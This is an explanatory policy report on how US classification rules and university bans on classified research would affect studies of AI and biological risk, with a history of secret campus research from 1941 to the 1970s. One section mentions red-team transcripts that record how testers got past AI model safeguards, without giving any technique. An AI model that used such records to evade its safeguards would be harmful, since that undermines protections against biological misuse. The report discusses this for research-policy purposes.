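# University bans on classified research and what they would mean for AI-biosecurity studies

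## What classification is and what a university ban forbids

Classified information is information that a government has formally marked as secret. Only people who have official permission and need the information for their work may see it. Many research universities in the United States have classified research bans, which are rules against projects that use or produce such information. Some bans apply only on campus, and others apply everywhere.

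Since about 2023, academics, AI companies and governments have been testing how much AI systems help people do dangerous biological work and how well safeguards prevent it. The results are called AI-bio findings here. If a government classified them, universities that ban classified research could not hold them. The work would have to move to national laboratories, defence contractors, institutes with cleared staff or the AI developers themselves, where secrecy is allowed. Academics would then lose much of their role in independent scrutiny, meaning checks by people who have enough access to find errors and who neither made the claim nor depend on those who did. No government appears to have proposed classifying all AI-bio findings, but existing rules already allow an agency to classify individual findings in some circumstances.

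Suppose a university team recruits people with no laboratory training, gives half of them an AI model and the other half only a search engine, and measures how far each group gets with a set of laboratory tasks. This is an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI system. An official at a federal agency reads the draft paper and decides that the result should be secret, fearing an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Whether the official can act on that fear depends mostly on who paid for the study, whose data the team used and what the team signed.

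### The conditions for classification

Presidents, rather than Congress, have written most American secrecy rules. The current ones are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed on 29 December 2009. The full text is on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page. The order was still in force on 17 August 2026, when the director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system from within the National Archives, wrote in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* that it defines the rules for Confidential, Secret and Top Secret information.

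Under section 1.1 of the order, an agency can classify information only if four conditions are all met. An official with "original classification authority" must make the decision. The information must be owned or controlled by the US government, or produced by or for it. It must belong to one of the eight categories in section 1.4. The official must also judge that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe that damage. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage", Secret if it is "serious damage", and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage".

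For the uplift study, the official could easily meet three of these conditions. Original classification authority belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials the president designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. No university or company has it. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* (2026) reports that an Air Force notice of August 2026 put the number of officials with this authority in the hundreds and linked their outdated tools to frequent overclassification. The categories are broad, and include scientific matters relating to national security, the development or use of weapons of mass destruction, and the vulnerabilities of systems, which might cover a weak safeguard in an AI model. The official could argue that publishing a result would cause damage by showing would-be attackers which model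 is worth using. Officials may not classify when they have significant doubt about the need, but the order gives nobody a right to sue them over it.

The condition about government ownership, production or control protects the team. Suppose a private foundation paid for the study, the university collected the data itself and no agency supplied anything. The government then neither owns nor controls the result, and nobody produced it on the government's behalf. The official can ask the team to hold the paper back but cannot classify it under the order. The order's list of people subject to sanctions also covers only federal officers and employees and the government's contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, so it leaves out a researcher with no such tie to the government.

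The boundary is less sharp than this suggests, because Section 6.1 of the order defines 47 terms but not "control". The closest guidance is the order's definition of "records", which includes material that a contractor or grantee creates if the contract or grant puts it under the sponsoring agency's control. Whether an agency controls research material therefore depends largely on the wording of the individual agreement.

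Scientists sometimes point to section 1.7(b), which forbids officials to classify basic research "not clearly related to the national security". The clause would help a team that tested an AI tutor on ordinary laboratory skills to improve teaching. It would help much less if the team's grant proposal had cited the danger of biological attack to justify the study, because the team would already have stated the connection to national security in writing.

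An official who cannot set an earlier release date classifies the information for ten years, or up to 25 if its sensitivity requires. AI developers replace their models within months, so a ten-year classification would last long after a model was out of use. Cleared holders can challenge the classification and members of the public can request a review, with final appeals going to an interagency panel. In August 2026 that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting, and ISOO attributed over half of them to agencies that had missed their own deadlines.

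### The nuclear exception

Nuclear weapons information follows a different rule, usually called "born secret". The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category, Restricted Data, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* definition describes as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (the material that fuels weapons and reactors), and the use of that material to produce energy. The National Academies explained that the Energy Department has read the act to mean that such information is secret from the moment it exists, without any decision by an official or any government involvement. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, it stays restricted until the government determines that publishing it would pose no undue risk. Order 13526 does not change these rules.

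If the university team in the example had worked out something about weapon design instead of testing novices with a chatbot, the source of its money would not have mattered. The regulations soften this "born secret" doctrine for private work by requiring an official decision to classify it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* (RD stands for Restricted Data), only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information. They must make the decision in writing and may not delegate it. The department must also publish a notice, which need not reveal any details. The same regulations presume that basic science, explicitly including biology and medicine, is unclassified.

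Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Lauren Harper wrote in *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) that executive orders govern classification almost exclusively, and that nuclear weapons information is the most notable exception.

Copying the nuclear model for AI and biology would mean adopting one of its lesser-known duties. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)* prohibits people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy of suspected nuclear secrets they find in the open literature. The rule is reasonable, since an expert's comment can tell an adversary which published claim is right. But applied to biology, it would stop a cleared professor from publicly correcting a mistaken claim about what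 an AI model can do.

### How secrecy could still reach a university study

A university study that starts as open research can still become secret, most likely through its funding. A federal contract can specify classified work from the outset. The university then needs a facility clearance, which is official permission for an organisation to hold or produce classified information. Each researcher needs a security clearance, which is permission to see that information. The government grants security clearances after a background check, and rarely to foreign nationals.

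Federal grants are a less obvious case. Most of them pay for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share openly. Under NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive, classification is the means of control when national security requires the government to restrict such research. Shea (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, described the federal policy in the same way. Order 13526 has a procedure for classifying grantees' results, although one could argue that grantees work to advance knowledge and do not produce results "for" the government. A grantee who believes that a result requires classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The George Washington University's *Classified Research Policy* states that the government can later classify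 the results of unclassified federally sponsored work.

Using classified government data can also make a study classified, without any new decision about the study itself. Anyone who extracts or summarises classified material must carry its markings over to the new document. This is called derivative classification, and it doesn't require original classification authority. Harper cited 49 million derivative decisions in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, and 58,501 original ones, a ratio of more than 800 to one. A team that used a classified threat assessment to choose its laboratory tasks could easily produce a classified paper, even if its participants, funding and measurements all came from the university.

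Researchers may also sign agreements with AI developers. A team may need a version of a model without its safeguards, or records of how people used it, and the developer may demand confidentiality or a right to review the paper in return. A company has no power to classify information, so such a contract does not make anything classified, but it can still keep a result from the public and involve the government indirectly. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies in May 2026 to deploy AI on its classified networks, ExecutiveGov reported. The following month, a presidential order asked AI companies to give federal agencies access to some new models as much as 30 days ahead of other partners, though it did not oblige them to, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Results from the government's own tests of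 those models clearly meet the ownership condition. It is much less clear whether the government "controls" a developer's own findings, and a university that relied on them would face the same uncertainty.

Finally, Congress could pass a new law. The Supreme Court has suggested that Congress may set classification procedures, subject to the limits of executive privilege, and the Congressional Research Service (2011) cited the Atomic Energy Act as an example. A "born secret" statute for dangerous biology would remove the ownership condition and would almost certainly face a First Amendment challenge. Congress could also legislate in the other direction, as Harper proposes, by setting rules that lead agencies to classify less. For decades, patent law has imposed a narrower form of secrecy on private work by letting the government order an inventor to keep an application secret. The House Committee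 on Government Operations covered invention secrecy, public cryptography and nuclear data together in a report to the 96th Congress (1979 to 1981). Patent secrecy is unlikely to affect a team that measures novices' performance and seeks no patent.

Agencies can also restrict information without classifying it. Controlled unclassified information is unclassified information that US law or policy requires holders to protect. CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked in 2026 for a law that would let the defence secretary refuse public-access requests for it. Agencies, companies and universities can also use managed access, which gives vetted users restricted data, models or results without classifying them. A university ban on classified research does not automatically exclude either arrangement.

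### What a ban forbids

A typical ban keeps classified projects, and usually classified documents, off campus and stops students from earning degrees with secret work. George Washington University, for example, neither stores classified data nor provides clearances, though its staff may do classified work elsewhere as private consultants. One common reason for a ban is that researchers cannot publish secret results freely, so colleagues outside the project cannot review them and universities have trouble weighing them in decisions on degrees and promotions. Another is that clearance rules would shut most foreign students out of the laboratory. Colorado State University's *Classified Research* describes the university as a "haven of free inquiry". Bans vary in strictness, and the University of Iowa's *Principles Governing Access to Research Information* (2024) records a change from a flat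 prohibition to case-by-case approval. Some universities with open campuses also manage an affiliated laboratory that is separate from the academic departments and often does classified work, as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology does with Lincoln Laboratory.

### Which findings an agency might want to classify

AI-bio findings differ in which part is sensitive. This matters because Order 13526 tells officials to mark which portions of a document are classified and, whenever practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in a separate addendum. If only the details are dangerous, an agency can withhold them and let the university publish the rest.

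Red-team transcripts fit that description well. They record testers' attempts to get past a model's safeguards, and a reader could copy the successful ones. The overall finding, such as the share of attempts that succeeded, is far less useful to an attacker. Publishing it before the developer has fixed the weakness does alert attackers to it, but that is a reason to delay publication more than to keep the finding secret for years.

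Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which researchers score models, are also sensitive mainly in their details. The questions and answers may gather scattered expert knowledge in one place, while the score is only a number. Under the order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal something that the separate items do not. A question set drawn entirely from published papers could therefore be classified if the government owns or controls it. Researchers have their own reason to keep the questions private, since a model trained on them will get a misleadingly high score.

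Biological design models are AI systems trained on biological data that propose new molecules or sequences. Tests of these models are harder to divide into classified and unclassified parts. The designs may be dangerous, and someone who had assumed a certain kind of design was impossible could learn from a report that a model can produce it. An agency could have grounds to withhold both the designs and the report.

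The only sensitive part of an uplift study may be its result. A careful team can run the whole experiment on harmless stand-in tasks from an ordinary laboratory course, so that its methods contain nothing that isn't in a textbook. An official would then have only the comparison between the two groups to worry about. Putting that comparison in an addendum would not help, because other scientists, regulators and the public would need it to judge the risk. If the agency withheld it, outside reviewers could examine the study's design but not check its result.

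## Secret research leaves the campus, 1941 to 1975

American universities first did secret weapons research on a large scale during the Second World War. Some continued for another twenty years or more, and between 1967 and 1973 several transferred the work to outside organisations after students and faculty objected. These transfers are the best available evidence of where research goes when a university will not keep it on campus, and who can still see it afterwards.

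### Wartime secrecy and the first biological weapons programme

In 1940 the National Defense Research Committee, which organised American science for the war, asked selected universities to manage weapons research instead of relying on government laboratories and industry. Killian (1982), a former president of MIT, called the decision revolutionary in *A Brief Analysis of University Research and Development Efforts*. He counted more than 800 wartime research contracts with nonprofit institutions, mainly universities, at a cost of over $330 million.

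MIT's largest project was the Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar under a deliberately misleading name. *In the Public Interest* (Chan, Friedman and colleagues, 2002), a faculty committee's account of MIT's secrecy rules, reports that the laboratory started with 50 people in 10,000 square feet and ended the war with nearly 4,000 people and a yearly budget of $13 million. All of its work was secret. The FBI investigated staff before they received security clearances and signed secrecy agreements. After the war, staff published what they had learned in 28 volumes, which physicists and engineers used as textbooks for at least a generation.

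Biology took a different course. Its secret weapons programme was centred at an Army site in Maryland, Camp Detrick (later Fort Detrick), and ran until 1969. Ira Baldwin, a soil microbiologist at the University of Wisconsin, knew that his colleague E. B. Fred had been travelling to Washington for more than a year, but not why. At a National Academy of Sciences meeting there in December 1942, Fred told him that Academy scientists had been working secretly with the military since the autumn of 1941 to find out whether germs could be practical weapons. *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War* (Vogel, 2021), a history of the programme, opens with this scene. Prominent microbiologists organised the research and staffed Detrick during the war, and microbiologists kept their influence with the military during the Cold War.

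Biological weapons research therefore depended much less on a university campus than radar research had. Universities supplied people and advice. The military also built extensive ties with civilian institutions in the 1950s and 1960s, according to *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* (Wright, 1990), and these led to a few university research contracts.

Because of secrecy, scientists who worked on the programme gave up some of the usual rewards of publication. According to Vogel, some leading microbiologists lobbied to soften the secrecy rules while defending them in public, and some of the military's scientific advisers helped to discipline dissent among their colleagues. Critics had to give opinions on research that they were not always allowed to see. One of them, Theodor Rosebury of Columbia University, had co-written a report on biological weapons that the Academy group read in 1942.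 By January 1948 he was lecturing publicly in New York on bacterial warfare and peace. Few other critics had his inside knowledge, and academics without clearances would similarly lack it if AI-bio findings became secret.

Killian wrote that universities wound up most of their secret projects soon after the war and moved the main survivors off campus. He overstated the change when he added that in practically all cases they banned secret work on campus. At his own university, MIT, the Research Laboratory of Electronics, which inherited the Radiation Laboratory's basic research, took on more classified work as the years passed. Killian, then president, thought that classified research did not belong on the Cambridge campus, and MIT moved the laboratory's classified work to Lincoln Laboratory, the air defence laboratory it set up off campus in the early 1950s. Even so, MIT's Center for International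 Studies did not dismantle its last room of classified files until 1972, as Chan and colleagues note.

By the mid-1960s Stanford, Columbia, Michigan and Pennsylvania all had classified projects. In *Scholars and Secrecy*, a Wall Street Journal report, Carlson (1967) cited a Pentagon official's estimate that about $34 million of the $290 million in research contracts that universities received from the Pentagon in fiscal year 1967, or roughly 12 per cent, involved classified projects. Most of the money paid for unclassified research, so a university could drop its secret work without losing most of its Pentagon funding, though the loss would fall heavily on a few engineering laboratories.

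### Spicerack and Summit

The closest case to the subject of this report is the University of Pennsylvania, whose Institute for Cooperative Research studied chemical and biological warfare. The dispute there centred on two secret contracts, Spicerack for the Air Force and Summit for the Army. According to Carlson, the contracts were for assessing the effectiveness of chemical and biological warfare and were worth $1 million.

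Public protest began in October 1965. In a letter held by the University of Pennsylvania Archives, one campus official warned another of civil disobedience outside what protesters called a "hidden, top-secret bacteriological warfare unit". Students for a Democratic Society, the main student organisation of the New Left, and a Philadelphia antiwar committee demonstrated outside the institute that month. The university acknowledged that it did research on biological and chemical warfare but said the work was defensive. In January 1966 its president, Gaylord Harnwell, said the institute's work had no direct relation to the Vietnam War.

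By October 1966, when antiwar protesters held another rally, the university was reporting that it had disbanded the institute, but the contracts continued for several months after the institute closed. An organisation can close while its secret projects continue under another name, and outsiders who cannot see the contracts have trouble telling whether the work has stopped.

Faculty members objected first and students joined them later, according to Horning (2012), who catalogued the papers of Harnwell's assistant for federal relations. The faculty argued that secret, unpublished research contradicted the university's purpose of sharing knowledge. Many students were also protesting the war.

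Herbert Spiro, a Penn political scientist, explained the faculty position in a letter to The New York Times, *Secret Research at Universities* (1966). He agreed with the newspaper that opposition to the war had nothing to do with the question. He also accepted that scholars sometimes had good reasons to withhold findings, such as public health or consideration for living people, and he thought nobody had a duty to publish. But he worried about the effect of secret research on colleagues. He argued that people in a university develop knowledge together, and cannot do this well if the institution guards classified material and applies national security criteria alongside academic ones.

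Spiro therefore wanted Penn to refuse secret contracts rather than accept them and rely on safeguards over what they produced. Harvard already refused them, except in all-out war. He added that scholars who wished to do military research had many other institutions to choose from and should leave the university. Moving every secret project at Penn across the street would have fully satisfied his argument, but it would have achieved almost nothing for someone who wanted the United States to stop studying these weapons.

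Defenders of secret research made several arguments in these years, at Penn and elsewhere. At the University of Pittsburgh, the physicist Thomas Donahue, who had a secret project of his own, told colleagues that much classified research was defensive, that some of it had to be done in a university, and that a complete ban would be morally indefensible. Pentagon officials told Carlson that a project became classified whenever its researchers used secret information, but that the researchers could still publish findings that revealed none of it. The officials conceded that the sponsoring agency usually kept the right to review a paper first.

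This last defence is weaker than it sounds, because an agency that can review a paper can delay or cut it, and colleagues without clearances cannot check whether the cuts changed the conclusion. Stanford officials also worried about review clauses in contracts that would not normally have been classified, which one official described as a back door to classification. They turned down an Agency for International Development contract for a graduate programme in Argentina because the agency wanted to review all research by participating professors and students and have the power to bar publication.

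Harnwell tried to end the quarrel at Penn by transferring the two contracts to the University City Science Center. Horning writes that this angered the critics further because they saw the transfer as a way to keep the projects unofficially under university control. Goldstein's *Agent Orange on Campus* dates the dispute from 1965 to 1967. It reached its height when some professors threatened to wear gas masks at graduation. Administrators gave up both contracts in the spring of 1967.

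The work went to the research subsidiary of Booz, Allen & Hamilton, a Chicago management consultancy. A Pentagon official told Carlson that the department had lost a very experienced source of research and might need a year to get work of the same quality from another contractor. This is one official's estimate, made when the Pentagon was trying to discourage other universities from following Penn, but it suggests that a contract can move within weeks and leave much of the expertise behind.

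Penn did not adopt a general rule until 1970, when it pledged never to accept agreements that restricted the publication of results or required its people to obtain clearances, according to *A controversial new policy* (Duarte and Rose, 2003). Duarte and Rose wrote the column for the student newspaper in response to news that administrators were considering a return to secret research.

### Laboratories that universities gave up

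Penn only had to end two contracts. Other universities had whole laboratories whose staff and buildings depended on secret work, and they took longer to give these up. Attitudes were changing quickly by the autumn of 1967. The Federation of American Scientists polled some 300 colleges and universities that summer and found that many with no previous policy on secret contracts were beginning to restrict them. New York University declined to renew a $44,000 contract to evaluate chemical weapons systems. At the University of Minnesota, a vice president asked the governing board and the new president, Malcolm Moos, to approve a classified contract whose details they could not be told. The board approved it over Moos's strong objection, and a newspaper later disclosed that the project concerned methods of interrogating prisoners of war. The Air Force soon withdrew the contract, reportedly for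 lack of money.

In the autumn of 1967, before it had a crisis over its own laboratory, Columbia University transferred the classified research of its Electronics Research Laboratories to a new nonprofit corporation, the Riverside Research Institute. Officials said the institute would have no corporate or financial connection with the university. They had reason to be explicit, since Harnwell's critics at Penn had objected to such a connection.

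Stanford's position was more complicated because it had secret research in two places. The Stanford Electronics Laboratories did this work on campus, with the approval of many engineers. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) was a separate nonprofit a couple of miles away in Menlo Park. The university had founded it in 1946 to do contract research for industry in the western states. The main account of both is Leslie (1993), *The Cold War and American Science*.

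In May 1966 the Stanford administration admitted, under pressure, that the electronics laboratories had been running a CIA-sponsored study of communications and surveillance for eight years. Frederick Terman, the engineer who had built up Stanford's defence research, argued that academic freedom included the freedom to do classified work. He also pointed out that Harvard, despite its public ban, let professors do classified research as consultants or through joint programmes with MIT. "Some would call this hypocrisy, others expediency," he said. W. R. Rambo, who also defended the laboratories' contracts, added that nearly all of the faculty there and a third of the students held clearances. A faculty committee spent a year on the question, found little evidence that secrecy had damaged academic values, and defended full student participation.

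The university set aside the committee's findings during the protests of 1969. On 9 April students occupied the Applied Electronics Laboratory and held it for nine days. On 24 April the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus, and about $2 million of the electronics laboratories' contracts no longer qualified. By autumn the campus's Systems Techniques Laboratory had closed. Twenty-five of its staff moved to SRI, taking $800,000 in contracts with them, and another six started businesses.

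### The argument over selling SRI

Most protesters at Stanford also wanted to change what SRI did, and they disagreed sharply with people who wanted to be rid of it. By 1968 SRI was almost as large as the university, with 1,500 professional staff against 1,000 faculty members, and contract revenue of $64 million against the university's $76 million. Government contracts had brought in 82 per cent of SRI's revenue in 1965, and 78 per cent of that, or nearly two-thirds of SRI's income, came from the military. Since 1965 activists had been leaking details of its research on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency, apparently with help from inside.

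In October 1968 the acting president appointed a committee of twelve to consider what Stanford should do with SRI. The majority proposed that SRI buy itself from the university, with binding restrictions on chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other research that the majority considered morally offensive. Some members thought such restrictions too vague to enforce and wanted to sell SRI for the best price. A radical minority wanted Stanford to keep SRI and take control of it.

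Two of that minority, Bauer and Cleaver, wrote a dissenting report in April 1969. They pointed out that the university's trustees elected SRI's directors every year and could dissolve the corporation, and they wanted that power used. Their report proposed that the university community control SRI's research, that people affected by the research have some say in it, and that SRI stop all work related to the war in Southeast Asia and all work on chemical, biological and radiological warfare. They did not call for an end to all military research, and secrecy was not their main complaint.

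Many protesters opposed the sale for the same reason. Veterans of the April Third Movement, the coalition that had occupied the laboratory, keep an archive called A3M Reunion. It includes a plan for a Wall Street Journal advertisement, headed "SRI is a Bad Risk", to discourage a sale. One leaflet warned that Stanford's laboratory faculty might simply become consultants to an independent SRI. The student newspaper, the Stanford Daily, wanted the university to keep SRI, while the Palo Alto Times wanted it to cut the tie. At least one SRI employee wrote to the institute's president in support of the students, but a staff poll found considerable support for leaving Stanford and little sympathy for any restrictions.

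On 13 May 1969 Stanford's trustees voted to sell SRI without restrictions, although they hoped that it would take on more social research once independent. They argued that special restraints would cripple a first-rate research institution and that absorbing it would turn the university into something it was not meant to be. Under the January 1970 terms, SRI would pay Stanford 1 per cent of its gross operating revenue, up to $25 million. If SRI paid yearly and its revenue stayed at the 1969 level of $58 million, it would take about 43 years to reach that limit.

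The protesters were right that the sale gave up real powers, but they were less convincing about what those powers had achieved. Stanford's trustees could choose SRI's directors for more than twenty years, and in that time the institute became one of the country's largest nonprofit military contractors. A note by the editor who reprinted Bauer and Cleaver's report, drawing on Look magazine, describes an SRI physicist who said at a meeting that managers had pressured him into chemical warfare research. SRI fired him. University ownership had not protected him, but it had given him an audience that could argue over what he said. After the sale, Stanford's students and faculty had no formal way to take up a similar complaint.

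### MIT, Michigan and the laboratory that stayed

In 1969 MIT managed two large laboratories that did secret work. The Instrumentation Laboratory, which Charles Stark Draper had established in the 1930s, designed guidance systems for missiles and for the Apollo spacecraft. Its military work was heavily classified, but its Apollo work was not, because NASA insisted on openness. Secret work and teaching were so closely mixed that the laboratory had a "thesis declassification officer" until the late 1960s. Lincoln Laboratory, a classified facility that worked on air defence and related electronics, had also supported many graduate theses.

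After a stoppage of research on 4 March 1969, MIT's president, Howard Johnson, convened a panel under William Pounds, dean of the Sloan School of Management, to review both laboratories. The Pounds Panel proposed a better balance between military and civilian projects, closer educational links with the campus, an intensive effort to reduce classification and clearance barriers, and a standing committee to review the laboratories' work. It did not recommend getting rid of either laboratory. MIT set up the committee.

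The executive committee of MIT's governing corporation barred new work related to systems intended for operational deployment as military weapons. Johnson announced on 20 May 1970 that MIT could go on managing Lincoln Laboratory much as before but could not keep responsibility for the Instrumentation Laboratory under that restriction. The Instrumentation Laboratory took Draper's name that year and became an independent nonprofit corporation in 1973, at what Chan and colleagues call severe financial cost to MIT.

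MIT's directive restricted research according to its purpose, not its secrecy. The institute kept a laboratory that operated as a classified facility and gave up one whose best-known project was open. Under Penn's pledge of 1970, the test was whether people could publish the research. A rule like MIT's would probably allow a classified study of AI and biological risk, since nobody deploys such a study as a weapon, but Penn's would exclude it even if its purpose were defensive.

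After several years of campus protest, the University of Michigan gave up its Willow Run Laboratories in 1972, and they became the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan (ERIM). *Military Research*, an article in the Ann Arbor Sun, a local newspaper hostile to the work, reported that the university's defence research money had fallen from $12 million a year in the mid-1960s to $3.5 million in fiscal year 1974. It attributed the fall to the loss of Willow Run, long-term trends in military spending and the protests.

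The table below sets out what each university did and what became of the secret work.

| Work and scale | University's decision | New home | Secret or military work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicerack and Summit, Pennsylvania ($1 million) | Gave up the contracts, spring 1967 | Research subsidiary of Booz, Allen & Hamilton | Continued, with an expected loss of quality for about a year |
| Classified research of the Electronics Research Laboratories, Columbia | Transferred it, autumn 1967 | Riverside Research Institute, a new nonprofit | Passed to the new institute |
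| Stanford Electronics Laboratories (about $2 million in classified contracts) | Barred classified research, April 1969 | SRI, in part | Staff took $800,000 in contracts to SRI |
| SRI, Stanford (1,500 professional staff, $64 million revenue in 1968) | Voted to sell, May 1969; set terms, January 1970 | Itself, as an independent institute | Free of any restriction by Stanford |
| Instrumentation Laboratory, MIT | Announced separation, May 1970; complete in 1973 | Charles Stark Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit | Still a defence-supported laboratory in 2002 |
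| Willow Run Laboratories, Michigan (about 440 academic and student employees in 1967) | Separated, 1972 | ERIM | Radar work for the Air Force continued |
| Lincoln Laboratory, MIT | Kept, May 1970 | MIT | Continued under MIT's management |

### Whether the work stopped, and who lost sight of it

Most of this research continued. Of the laboratories in the table, only Stanford's Systems Techniques Laboratory closed because its university let it go, and part of its work continued at SRI. The projects that ended were mostly small or in the social sciences, such as New York University's chemical weapons contract, the interrogation study at Minnesota and the classified projects that MIT's Center for International Studies had chosen to phase out. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, concludes that the upheaval changed some universities' contracting policies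 "but with ambiguous results".

Classified research probably shrank somewhat when it left campus, although the figures are hard to interpret. At most 40 per cent of the Stanford electronics laboratories' $2 million in classified contracts moved to SRI, because the $800,000 transferred may not all have been for classified work. Some of the rest may have gone with the six people who started businesses, and some may have lapsed. Michigan's defence funding fell sharply, but mostly because Willow Run's money moved off the university's books. Penn is the only case in which the customer said the work had suffered.

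Students had more to lose than professors when laboratories left campus. The Michigan Daily's *Classification Brings Cash, Problems* (1967) found that all of Willow Run's 270 academic employees and about 170 student employees held clearances or were getting them. At the Cooley laboratory, on Michigan's campus, 48 of the 80 staff were students. One doctoral student there had written a thesis with a public volume on theory and a secret volume on applications, and only the public volume counted as the dissertation. When such laboratories left, students could no longer assume that their university place came with a job there. Lincoln Laboratory continued to take MIT's graduate students because MIT kept the laboratory.

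Some people had never had access to secret research. Ten or eleven of Cooley's staff were foreign nationals whom the government would not clear. The university also advertised a summer radar course that admitted only US citizens with a Secret clearance and a certified need to know. When a laboratory moved off campus, the only change for these people was that they no longer worked beside projects they could not see.

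Professors could usually still find a way to work with the off-campus laboratories. Before the sale, 53 Stanford consultants were working for SRI, by Bauer and Cleaver's count, and 14 SRI staff had teaching positions at the university. In Michigan, an engineering professor was soon doing unclassified work for ERIM under a subcontract. MIT's faculty committee was still recommending Draper in 2002 as an off-campus place for professors to use classified material.

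Access of this kind is hard for outsiders to trace. *Military Research* reported that a Michigan professor needed only one classified contract to see all the classified documents he wanted, and that professors then designed open research around military problems without mentioning those problems in their papers. In a course that began in the autumn of 1969, Stanford graduate students compared about a hundred Pentagon contracts with what the professors in charge said about them. According to Leslie, the professors described broad scientific questions, while their sponsors described narrower military uses. Readers of the published papers would have seen only the professors' descriptions.

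The universities also lost their say over what secret research was for. While the laboratories belonged to them, student newspapers could report on secret contracts, as the Michigan Daily did in October 1967 when it disclosed about $9 million worth of classified projects. Faculty committees could question the managers, and the Pounds Panel could examine particular weapons projects. Nobody on campus had the same standing to question Booz, Allen & Hamilton. But there is little sign that these newspapers and committees checked whether classified findings were correct. Researchers often could not show their results even to colleagues in the same department who lacked clearances, so scientific checking was limited to cleared people both before and after the laboratories left.

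These cases are only partly comparable to AI-bio research. Willow Run and SRI had hundreds of staff, their own buildings and long-standing customers, and could change owners with little interruption. An academic group that runs uplift studies may consist of a few people and their students. If the study became classified, the contract could move to a new group that lacks the original team's experience, as happened with Spicerack. Classification would also end outside checking of the work, which the secret laboratories of the 1960s had never had.

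### The question of open defence research, 1970

President Nixon, not campus protest, ended the American biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, when he renounced biological weapons and confined research to defensive purposes such as immunisation and safety. Scientists outside the programme helped bring this about, and thousands had signed a petition to President Johnson in 1967. Wright thinks the exact reasons for the decision remain obscure. She suggests that the military doubted the weapons' value, and that American leaders did not want to encourage weapons that would give weaker countries a cheap means of mass destruction.

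The decision reopened the question of who should do the remaining research, and whether they should do it in secret. On 11 March 1970 Ivan Bennett, who chaired a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee (1970), wrote to the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson. He asked whether the country needed a special programme of defence against biological attack, beyond ordinary research on infectious disease, and how much of it should take place in government laboratories. He also asked whether university scientists would be willing to take part, given the "growing distrust of and opposition to defense-related research on many campuses". Finally, he asked whether the whole programme could be open and still serve national security, and he invited anyone who thought some of it should be classified to describe which part.

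Bennett's questions show how much the protests had changed the government's assumptions. In 1940 officials broke with precedent by choosing universities to manage weapons research. Thirty years later a presidential panel was asking whether it would be unwise to rely on them for a large share of that work.

A paper by Meselson dated 10 July 1970, *Should the United States Conduct Defensive Biological Research in Secret?*, is in the same file as the letter. It answers the last question, though it does not mention the letter. Meselson began with the best argument for secrecy, that scientists needed to develop new biological agents to design defences against them, and would have to do so in secret. He replied that useful protective equipment did not depend on knowing the properties of every possible agent. He knew of no example that justified developing new ones, though he thought independent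 scientists of high standing should review the question periodically.

He then warned that such work could lead to an accidental release. It would preserve the technology of biological warfare and might put better weapons in the hands of people who had never renounced them. It would also damage belief in Nixon's renunciation, which many people had taken to mean that the United States would do no more secret biological research. If others thought that secret biological facilities existed, he wrote, it would be impossible to dispel the suspicion that they were developing weapons. He concluded that secrecy in any part of the programme would seriously damage the country's credibility and could undermine efforts to stop the spread of biological weapons.

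Meselson's case is strongest against creating new agents, the work he discussed in detail, and weaker against keeping some defensive results secret. Publishing a study that found a gap in the country's defences might help an attacker, and he did not weigh that risk against the credibility lost through secrecy. His argument has the same weakness when applied to AI. A government that secretly tested how much AI models help with biological attacks would give other governments a reason for suspicion, but publishing a detailed account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could help an attacker directly.

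The official policy left more room for secrecy than Meselson wanted. On the day of the renunciation, Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, signed a directive that still allowed research into the offensive aspects of biological agents where this was necessary to work out defences. Wright argues that this made what was allowed depend on the researchers' motive, and created a grey area where offensive and defensive work were hard to tell apart. Outsiders have little basis for judging motive unless they can see the research.

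The programme itself shrank. The Army moved its research on agents and toxins to a command under the Surgeon General, the Department of Agriculture took over work on crop diseases, and in 1975 funding for the chemical and biological programmes fell to its lowest point since the war. Bridger recounts that Nixon also dismantled the White House's system of outside advice, to which Bennett's panel had belonged, after several presidential science advisers publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. The Biological Weapons Convention, the international treaty that bans the weapons, came into force in 1975 with no provisions for verifying compliance, and Wright notes that it depended largely on the good faith of member governments.

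## Open research, biodefence and the bird flu papers, 1982 to 2012

By the mid-1970s most universities that had done secret research kept classified projects off campus and open ones on it. Around 1980 federal officials began looking for ways to control unclassified campus research. Universities resisted for about five years and won a rule, NSDD-189, that still governs when a federally funded study of AI and biology could become secret.

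### The dispute over "sensitive" research

In the late 1970s, intelligence and security officials came very close to classifying MIT research on computer network security and on two-key cryptography, a way of sending secret messages without first agreeing on a shared key. Paul Gray, MIT's president in the 1980s, recalled the episode in *Security versus Openness* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003). Instead of classifying the work, the government settled for a voluntary system in which cryptographers sent manuscripts to the National Security Agency and negotiated changes before publication.

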